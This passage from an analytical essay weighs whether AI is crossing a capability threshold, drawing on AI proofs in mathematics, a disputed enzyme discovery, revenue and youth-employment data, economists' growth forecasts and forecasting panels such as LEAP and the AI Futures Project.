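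The first reading is closer to what people normally mean by a discovery, since nobody denies Andrew Wiles credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem just because Fermat stated it first. The prediction has therefore probably failed for mathematics. A good test of the stronger reading would be whether an AI can pose and answer a question nobody has asked, and whether mathematicians then build on the result. They would still need to check how new the result was. Wood found that the unit distance proof used ideas closely resembling published work without crediting it, and said that a person who knew of that work and left it out would be guilty of "professional malpractice".

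### How each view explains the results

Supporters of the tool view can argue that mathematics was always likely to be among the first fields where AI excelled, because it gives the same quick, checkable feedback as programming. Nobody has to buy a product, change a law or retrain staff before a theorem counts as proved. Wiblin made this argument before most of the results came out, and said he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and focus more on cafés. Kai Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

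New proofs also arrive much faster than people come to understand them. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. This delay matters because much of the value of a famous proof lies in what mathematicians learn from it.

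But this explanation is easier to give in hindsight. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI solving even one more Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would not far outperform people who use it, except at tasks like chess, in which computation is decisive. Research mathematics would be a much larger exception. If most intellectual work also turned out to include a large part that a computer can check, the exceptions would start to undermine their general claim.

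On the threshold view, solving problems that defeated people for over a century is a change in kind. A problem's age alone does not show this, because Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after more than 350 years and nobody concluded that mathematicians had crossed a threshold. The pace of the AI results is stronger evidence, since Wiles worked on his proof for seven years, whereas the unit distance, Navier–Stokes, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP results all came within about six months.

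The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says it was reasonable to ask whether AI had solved earlier problems only because they happened to suit it. That explanation is much harder to defend for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at building AI.

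Some results in AI research can also be checked directly. An engineer can time a program or count an algorithm's steps, and the Fourier result is a discovery of this kind. The mathematical results therefore make it more likely that AI will find better algorithms. They are much weaker evidence that AI could make progress without large experiments on scarce chips, or that it could choose a good research programme.

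If results this strong by the end of 2026 had a 20% chance under the threshold view and a 10% chance under the tool view, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and an undecided person's confidence in the threshold view would rise from 50% to 67%. The 20% and 10% are guesses, and the results are not independent of METR's time horizons, since the same improvements in models probably explain much of both.

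### A judgement that lasted a few months

On 3 July 2026, Wiblin said that he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, given how well the subject suited it, and that the renaissance he had once expected had not arrived. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months after he said this. On 12 August, Howlett's Scientific American article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge released his proof 100 days after the article was published.

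Wiblin had good reasons for his caution, and he said he would change his mind if AI had sudden insights that reframed a whole problem. He thought that ability might carry over to AI research. Claude's chain of theta lifts may be such an insight. But Alpöge had already guided Claude to the right setting, and his short account does not show whether the idea came suddenly or after thousands of failed attempts.

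### A discovery that needs a laboratory

Biologists, unlike mathematicians, have to test their ideas on living things. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 hours of agent time, roughly the number of hours one person would work in ten years of full-time employment. But in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do.

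*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported a dispute over credit for the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

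The mathematical cases raise the same dispute over whether the AI assisted or made the discovery, but there the answer affects only who gets credit. The Riemann hypothesis is true regardless of who guided Claude, and volunteers could confirm the proof in a day. No program can confirm what an enzyme does, so researchers have to produce it, put it in cells and observe its effects. An AI that searched the databases in one hour instead of 21 would save them less than a day.

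## Adoption, jobs and economic growth

In most of the economy, as in the enzyme laboratory but unlike the Riemann proof, someone has to act on what AI produces before it is worth much. People who hold the tool view and people who hold the threshold view therefore expect much the same economy in the years before any threshold. Both groups expect the first clear effects to appear in office work such as programming, while national output and employment stay close to their earlier trends.

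Even a useful technology has little visible effect on national economic figures at first. If people used AI in 10% of working hours in 2030, up from 3% in 2024, and it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, output per hour would rise by a little under 2% over the six years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. American growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

Slow overall effects so far are therefore only weak evidence against a threshold still to come. As a rough guess, effects this slow were 95% likely under the tool view and 85% likely under the threshold view. The ratio of the second figure to the first, about 0.9, would lower an undecided person's confidence in the threshold view from 50% to 47%.

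### How much people use AI

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, close to half of all workers do, according to surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The share of working hours spent using AI is much smaller. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 3.35% for the United States in 2024. If half of all workers already used AI then, the average user spent about 7% of their working time using it, or less than three hours in a 40-hour week.

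Those surveys predate the coding agents that became popular in December 2025. An agent can work for hours while its user does something else, so the hours people spend working with AI may now understate how much AI does. Use also varies greatly between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by how often people use Claude to take over their tasks. The average occupation in the highest group accounts for 0.73% of conversations with Claude, compared with 0.05% in the lowest group.

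People who expect fast change often point out that AI has spread faster than personal computers did. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a survey that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the personal computer. They objected that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that the comparison ignored how many hours people spent using each.

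*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, by a scholar of technology studies on the blog How to Think About Technology (2026), makes a related argument. Early adopters show others what is possible, and the others try it and keep what works for them. When managers order their staff to use a tool, the managers are the ones adopting it, so ten thousand new users may reflect a single decision. The essay shows that people are adopting AI in a familiar way, but it gives little indication of how long they will take, because it has no figures and the process it describes could be fast or slow.

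Whether quick access counts as diffusion depends on the question. A billion people with access is already a large change for someone worried about fraud. For economic growth, the test is whether firms produce more with the same staff and equipment, and few can do that just by giving everyone a chatbot.

Rising chip rental prices suggest that AI use is deepening. Wiblin reports that renting an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025, even though the world's supply of computing power was tripling each year. Over the previous decade, the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen by about 30% a year. Demand must have grown even faster than supply, but some of that demand came from AI companies training new models rather than from their customers.

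### Extrapolating from revenue

Revenue reflects the amount of use more directly than the number of users does, because heavy users generally pay more. Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and over $11.5 billion in the second, according to documents that Fortune (2026) describes. Kitson (2026) reports in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* that it reached nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier and more than in the whole first half of 2026.

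In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing fast enough to multiply by 85 in a year. At that pace, it would equal the entire world's output in early 2028. He called this a naive extrapolation and warned that it was based on a very short period.

Revenue growth then slowed sharply, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Over four quarters, 144% growth would multiply revenue by about 35 (2.44⁴), while 47% growth would multiply it by about 4.7 (1.47⁴). The date when Anthropic's revenue would equal world output, roughly $120 trillion a year, therefore depends almost entirely on which growth rate one extrapolates.

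| Period of growth | Growth factor per year | Revenue would equal world output in |
|---|---|---|
| Five and a half months to mid-2026 | 85 | Early 2028 |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 35 | Mid-2028 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12 | Mid-2029 |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | Mid-2031 |

None of these dates is a sensible forecast, because customers have to pay Anthropic out of what they earn elsewhere. But adding just one quarter of data moved the date by about three years.

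Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. If chips were scarce, the slowdown may have happened because the company had more customers than it could serve, rather than because customers were losing interest.

OpenAI's revenue was also flat in the autumn. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) puts it at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. In July, Wiblin had thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, so its rate would have to more than double by December for the combined rate to reach that level.

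Different accounting methods also complicate comparisons between the companies. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, but Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) explains that a widely quoted $70 billion figure for OpenAI came from applying Anthropic's method.

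Despite its rapid growth, Anthropic's revenue is still small compared with a national economy. Even if all its customers were American, $68 billion a year would be about 0.2% of US output. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers benefit, since a firm that pays $1,000 for AI may save $10,000 or nothing.

### Fewer jobs for young people

Payrolls may show the effects of AI before national output does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to track the same set of American firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could take over or speed up.

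Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore at 89% of its earlier level instead of 110%, or 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap had been 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

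Firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not lose more of the young workers they already had. The best evidence that AI played a part is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude take over tasks, but not where they mostly use it for assistance. That pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer jobs.

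Education is a more serious rival explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything that hurts new graduates can look like an effect of AI. Without adjustment, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But if AI itself is reducing demand for graduates, adjusting for their share removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

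A general slowdown in hiring could also produce part of the pattern, because it affects new graduates looking for work more than people who already have jobs. Trends in the exposed and less exposed occupations also differed somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

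SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of that year, so any decline that began earlier had another cause. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar fall in early-career employment but no strong link to whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, the firms that adopted it would probably have cut back most, unless other firms were hiring less because they expected to adopt it soon.

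Evidence from other sources is equally mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) finds that since late 2022 employers in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Employers may have switched to temporary contracts or older recruits. Fewer people may also be leaving their jobs, which would reduce vacancies whether or not firms use AI.

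Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that the job market was weak for beginners in general, though AI could still have made it somewhat worse in exposed jobs.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports the largest estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attribute the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on the trend they chose. If firms hired ahead of their needs during the pandemic, they would have hired less afterwards even without AI. White-collar employment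 has actually fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

Even if AI caused the whole gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and somewhat more than half of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs are about 1% of all jobs in the sample. An effect that size within four years would be fast compared with the electrification of factories, but far smaller than the mass replacement of workers that some expect after AI crosses a capability threshold.

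### What economists expect from highly capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
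- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI had to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people, but respondents could assume that law or custom would delay its use. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts of average annual growth in American GDP over five years.

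| Scenario | Economists, 2025–29 | AI experts, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, in 20 years at 3.5% and in about 13 at 5.3%. The economists expect 3.5% growth in a world where machines do most things better than people, yet that is below the American average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973.

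Their most common reason was that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Many also mentioned the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories, along with an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest. Some thought rapid progress could reduce output if many people stopped working. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI.

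Under the economists' growth forecasts, the economy in 2050 is about 40% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. By Amdahl's law, making 29% of work instant and free would produce the same gain in an economy that needed all its kinds of work in fixed proportions. Anyone who accepts this forecast has to believe that society will leave much of AI's ability unused, or that the few tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else.

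Both are possible, but the forecasts may also be too close to historical growth rates. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed those rates prominently, which may have anchored the answers. The economists were also very unsure, with a median 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. A quarter of the AI experts put their central estimate at 10% or more.

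Economists disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it would arrive. In their forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the total variation, and disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.3%. Almost all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The result is less clear for people who expect superintelligence, because the rapid scenario covers everything from AI that slightly surpasses people to AI that far surpasses them. Two people could both expect that scenario while imagining very different AI systems.

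### If machines can supply the labour

Some growth economists expect far more than 5%, based on standard growth theory. A country can build as many machines as it can afford, but it cannot quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. In a common textbook model, where labour accounts for two thirds of production, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%.

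If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. Doubling the machines then doubles the labour as well, so output doubles and can pay for the next round of machines. Growth follows a simple formula:

growth rate = s × v − δ

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest in machines, v is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose people reinvest a quarter of output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents a year, the economy does not grow. At $1 it grows by 15% a year, and at $1.60 by 30%. Even if machines replace human labour, growth is therefore explosive only if they also quickly earn back what they cost.

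Automated research could keep improving the machines. If v rises every year, so does the growth rate, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey, and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, and found that this could produce such growth. Karger and colleagues also describe a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year but wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

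The formula allows for research raising v but not for scarcity lowering it. Each additional factory needs land, metal and electricity, and as these become scarce, a dollar buys less productive capacity. Any essential work that still needs people will also hold back growth, however many machines there are. Daron Acemoglu, who is much more sceptical about the near term, estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can now help with are either of low value or too hard to automate reliably.

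The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the forecasters in its survey who predicted the highest growth did so mostly because they expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh ageing populations and political trouble. Their argument depends on how much useful science can be done without slow experiments.

### What would separate the forecasts

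Some economic measures would reveal rapid AI progress much sooner than others. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2030:

| Measure | Recent figure | Slow scenario | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Annual growth in output per hour | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
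| Labour's share of income | 55.5% (2025) | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% (2025) | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Unemployment would hardly help distinguish the scenarios, since an ordinary recession can raise it by far more than one percentage point. The share of working hours differs threefold between the scenarios, so it should distinguish them much earlier. Neither this share nor electricity use can show whether explosive growth will follow, because both measure inputs to the economy rather than its output.

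If AI can replace only the textbook knowledge that beginners bring, the employment gap should stay among the young, but if it is learning the judgement that comes with experience, the gap should also appear among workers in their late twenties, then their thirties, in the same occupations. In one of the samples that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew about 7 points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, but most of that difference disappears after adjusting for education.

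Labour's share of income is a more useful indicator when combined with growth. If the share fell quickly while the economy grew by 2% a year, firms would be replacing people with machines that were only slightly cheaper. If it fell while growth kept rising, that would match the predictions of models of explosive growth. Average growth above 7% for five years would exceed the top of the economists' typical 80% range even for the rapid scenario, whereas 4% would be well within their forecasts.

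Returns on AI investment could give an earlier sign. Wiblin puts the industry's spending on data centres and equipment at about $600 billion in 2026. He estimates that those data centres would need about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return, because chips do not last long. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at about a fifth of that rate, though other companies also earn money from AI. If the models of explosive growth are right, revenue per dollar invested should rise as AI takes over more work, and robots and power stations should become cheaper to build. A rise in revenue alone could mean only that a shortage of chips had let AI companies charge more.

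## How forecasting panels and modellers divide their probability

Figures on jobs, growth and investment may not distinguish the two views for years, but forecasters have already assigned probabilities to views close to them. The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They mostly give probabilities for outcomes that can be checked later, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, and explain their reasoning in writing.

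Experts' answers hardly differ by profession. Of 408 comparisons between two groups of experts, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced about 20. This seems to conflict with Field and colleagues' interviews, in which researchers at leading AI companies were more confident than academics. But only 20 of LEAP's industry members work for one of five leading companies, so the panel provides little evidence about people at those companies.

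### Electricity or the Industrial Revolution

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities for the top three levels. Subtracting their sum from 100% gives the combined probability for the lower levels.

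| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or below | Credit cards, the video recorder | 30% | 34.5% |

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which is at Level 8. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution, which puts it at Level 9 or 10. Experts gave 35% to Level 8 and 35% to Levels 9 and 10 combined, while superforecasters gave 34% and 31.5%. Both groups therefore considered the two views about equally likely, and gave the remaining 30% and 34.5% to AI mattering less than either view predicts.

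The match is imperfect because the scale measures the size of an effect, while the two views differ on its cause. The printing press also counts as a technology of the millennium, although it spread through ordinary adoption. Conversely, a laboratory could automate its research in 2038, too late for society to change by 2040.

Experts now give a 70% probability to Level 8 (comparable to electricity) or higher and 35% to Level 9 or higher, up from 63% and 32% in the summer of 2025. Their probability that AI will matter less than electricity has therefore fallen by seven points, but they still consider Level 8 and the levels above it about equally likely. Among panellists who answered both times, superforecasters raised their forecasts more than experts did. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on the scale, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

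An average forecast of 35% could mean that every expert is unsure, or that about a third are certain the event will happen and the rest dismiss it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each accounted for about half of the variation across all questions in the early waves.

Someone without a strong opinion could use the panel's split as a starting probability. But by May 2026 the panellists could already have considered METR's time horizons and Claude Mythos Preview, so adjusting their odds for either could count the same evidence twice. OpenAI and Anthropic's solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis came later, so adjusting for them would not.

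### A 40% chance of AGI by 2050

In the same wave, LEAP asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as having a person do the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

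These products are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Three invented experts show the problem:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens at all | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' actual beliefs is 47.5%. Calculating the error in LEAP's case would require the individual answers.

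### Why the *AI 2027* authors expect it so much sooner

Three of the *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI when they signed the joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025. The AI Futures Project has since published forecasts for several narrower milestones, which are easy to confuse with one another and with AGI as LEAP defines it.

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
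|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, made in August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027, made in November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, made in November 2026 |

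*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August medians, which belong to Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland, in that order. The three forecasters are far less certain than their medians suggest. Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder arriving by June 2027 and another 10% on it arriving after October 2070.

Different definitions and assumptions explain some of the gap between LEAP's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price and recognised by most of a large panel, whereas the AI Futures Project counts a system that a company keeps to itself. Since August, the project's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible, while LEAP's respondents could allow for wars, laws and an agreed pause. These differences push LEAP's date later, but LEAP's definition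 also requires less skill, since outperforming nine professionals in ten is easier than matching the best.

Suppose recognition, cost and delays by governments together add five years. A panellist who shared a median of 2033 for the technology would then answer 2038, which still leaves 12 years to explain. Most of that gap must be a difference of belief, which also shows on a question where both groups use the same definition. LEAP's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and to have an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. That is one and a quarter doublings in four years, or one roughly every 39 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published a few weeks earlier.

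The panel's two answers together implied that a trend that had lasted for years would slow down abruptly. Experts may have had good reasons to expect this, such as limits on chips or data, but many may not have noticed the implication.

### How the modellers reach a date

In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

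months until an automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an automated coder would give and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The date depends more on how fast uplift is growing than on its current level, which sceptics usually dispute. METR's trials do suggest that people overestimate current uplift, but if AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the date moves back by just a year, to May 2029. Doubling D to ten months delays it to early 2030. The estimate of growth rests largely on surveys of Anthropic's own staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the trend is unaffected,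 but if their enthusiasm grew as the models improved, the surveys overstate the growth.

In November the project moved its dates much earlier, mainly because of an outside study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration.

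METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own index. On that index, models released after the April jump and up to September improved at roughly the old pace. METR also saw unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference. But its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't choose between these figures, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

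As a rough guess, METR had a 40% chance of reporting a doubling by now if the threshold view is true and a 20% chance if the tool view is true, since ordinary causes can also speed up research and an estimate this uncertain can be wrong. This gives a ratio of 2, the same as for the mathematical proofs. It should replace the earlier ratio of about 0.7 for Anthropic's steady index, because METR's study and the index both cover the same company's progress over overlapping months.

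Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI now progresses 1.7 times as fast as before. That matches taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives only 1.3. An acceleration of 1.7 would mean that progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of the project's model, the chance of that acceleration by November was less than 4%.

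The group then extrapolated several measures, including staff's reported productivity and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does by itself. The extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. The group also reran their model and kept only the simulations that matched an acceleration of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. This method is legitimate, but it uses one measurement to select a few unusually fast simulations, and if the true figure is 1.3, they kept the wrong ones. The group published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

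### What forecasters think acceleration would lead to

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey around the time GPT-5 came out. They asked eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Tripling meant that some two-year period would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

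| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The two groups almost agreed under this condition, and nearly all the change was in the superforecasters' estimates. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. This supports the CSET workshop's advice to watch long, messy research projects instead of tasks a computer can score.

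The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Experts generally took a tripling to imply AGI, whereas superforecasters pointed to physical limits and human intervention. Karger and colleagues found that economists also disagreed much more about the effects of capable AI than about its arrival. Eighteen people are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but an argument about the speed of research alone will not persuade the superforecasters that the world will be transformed.

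LEAP devoted its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, to automated AI research. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* show little sign of explosive progress. Experts expected the value of leading AI companies to rise about 40% by the end of 2030, from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million. They expected the share of beginners among technology companies' new hires to stay near 7% until 2040. A company whose AI could replace its researchers would probably be worth far more than $20 million per employee, so the typical panellist seems to picture AI as help for an existing workforce.

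### Too slow on capabilities, about right on the economy

Some of these forecasts have already been tested. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. His results and LEAP's agree in direction.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP's median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
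| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (LEAP's median expert) | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
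| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The 80% time horizon may since have passed the experts' milestone for 2030 too, four years early. On METR's newest tasks, the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week. If their 80% horizon is still a third to a fifth as long, as it was for earlier models, it is now between 8 and 13 hours.

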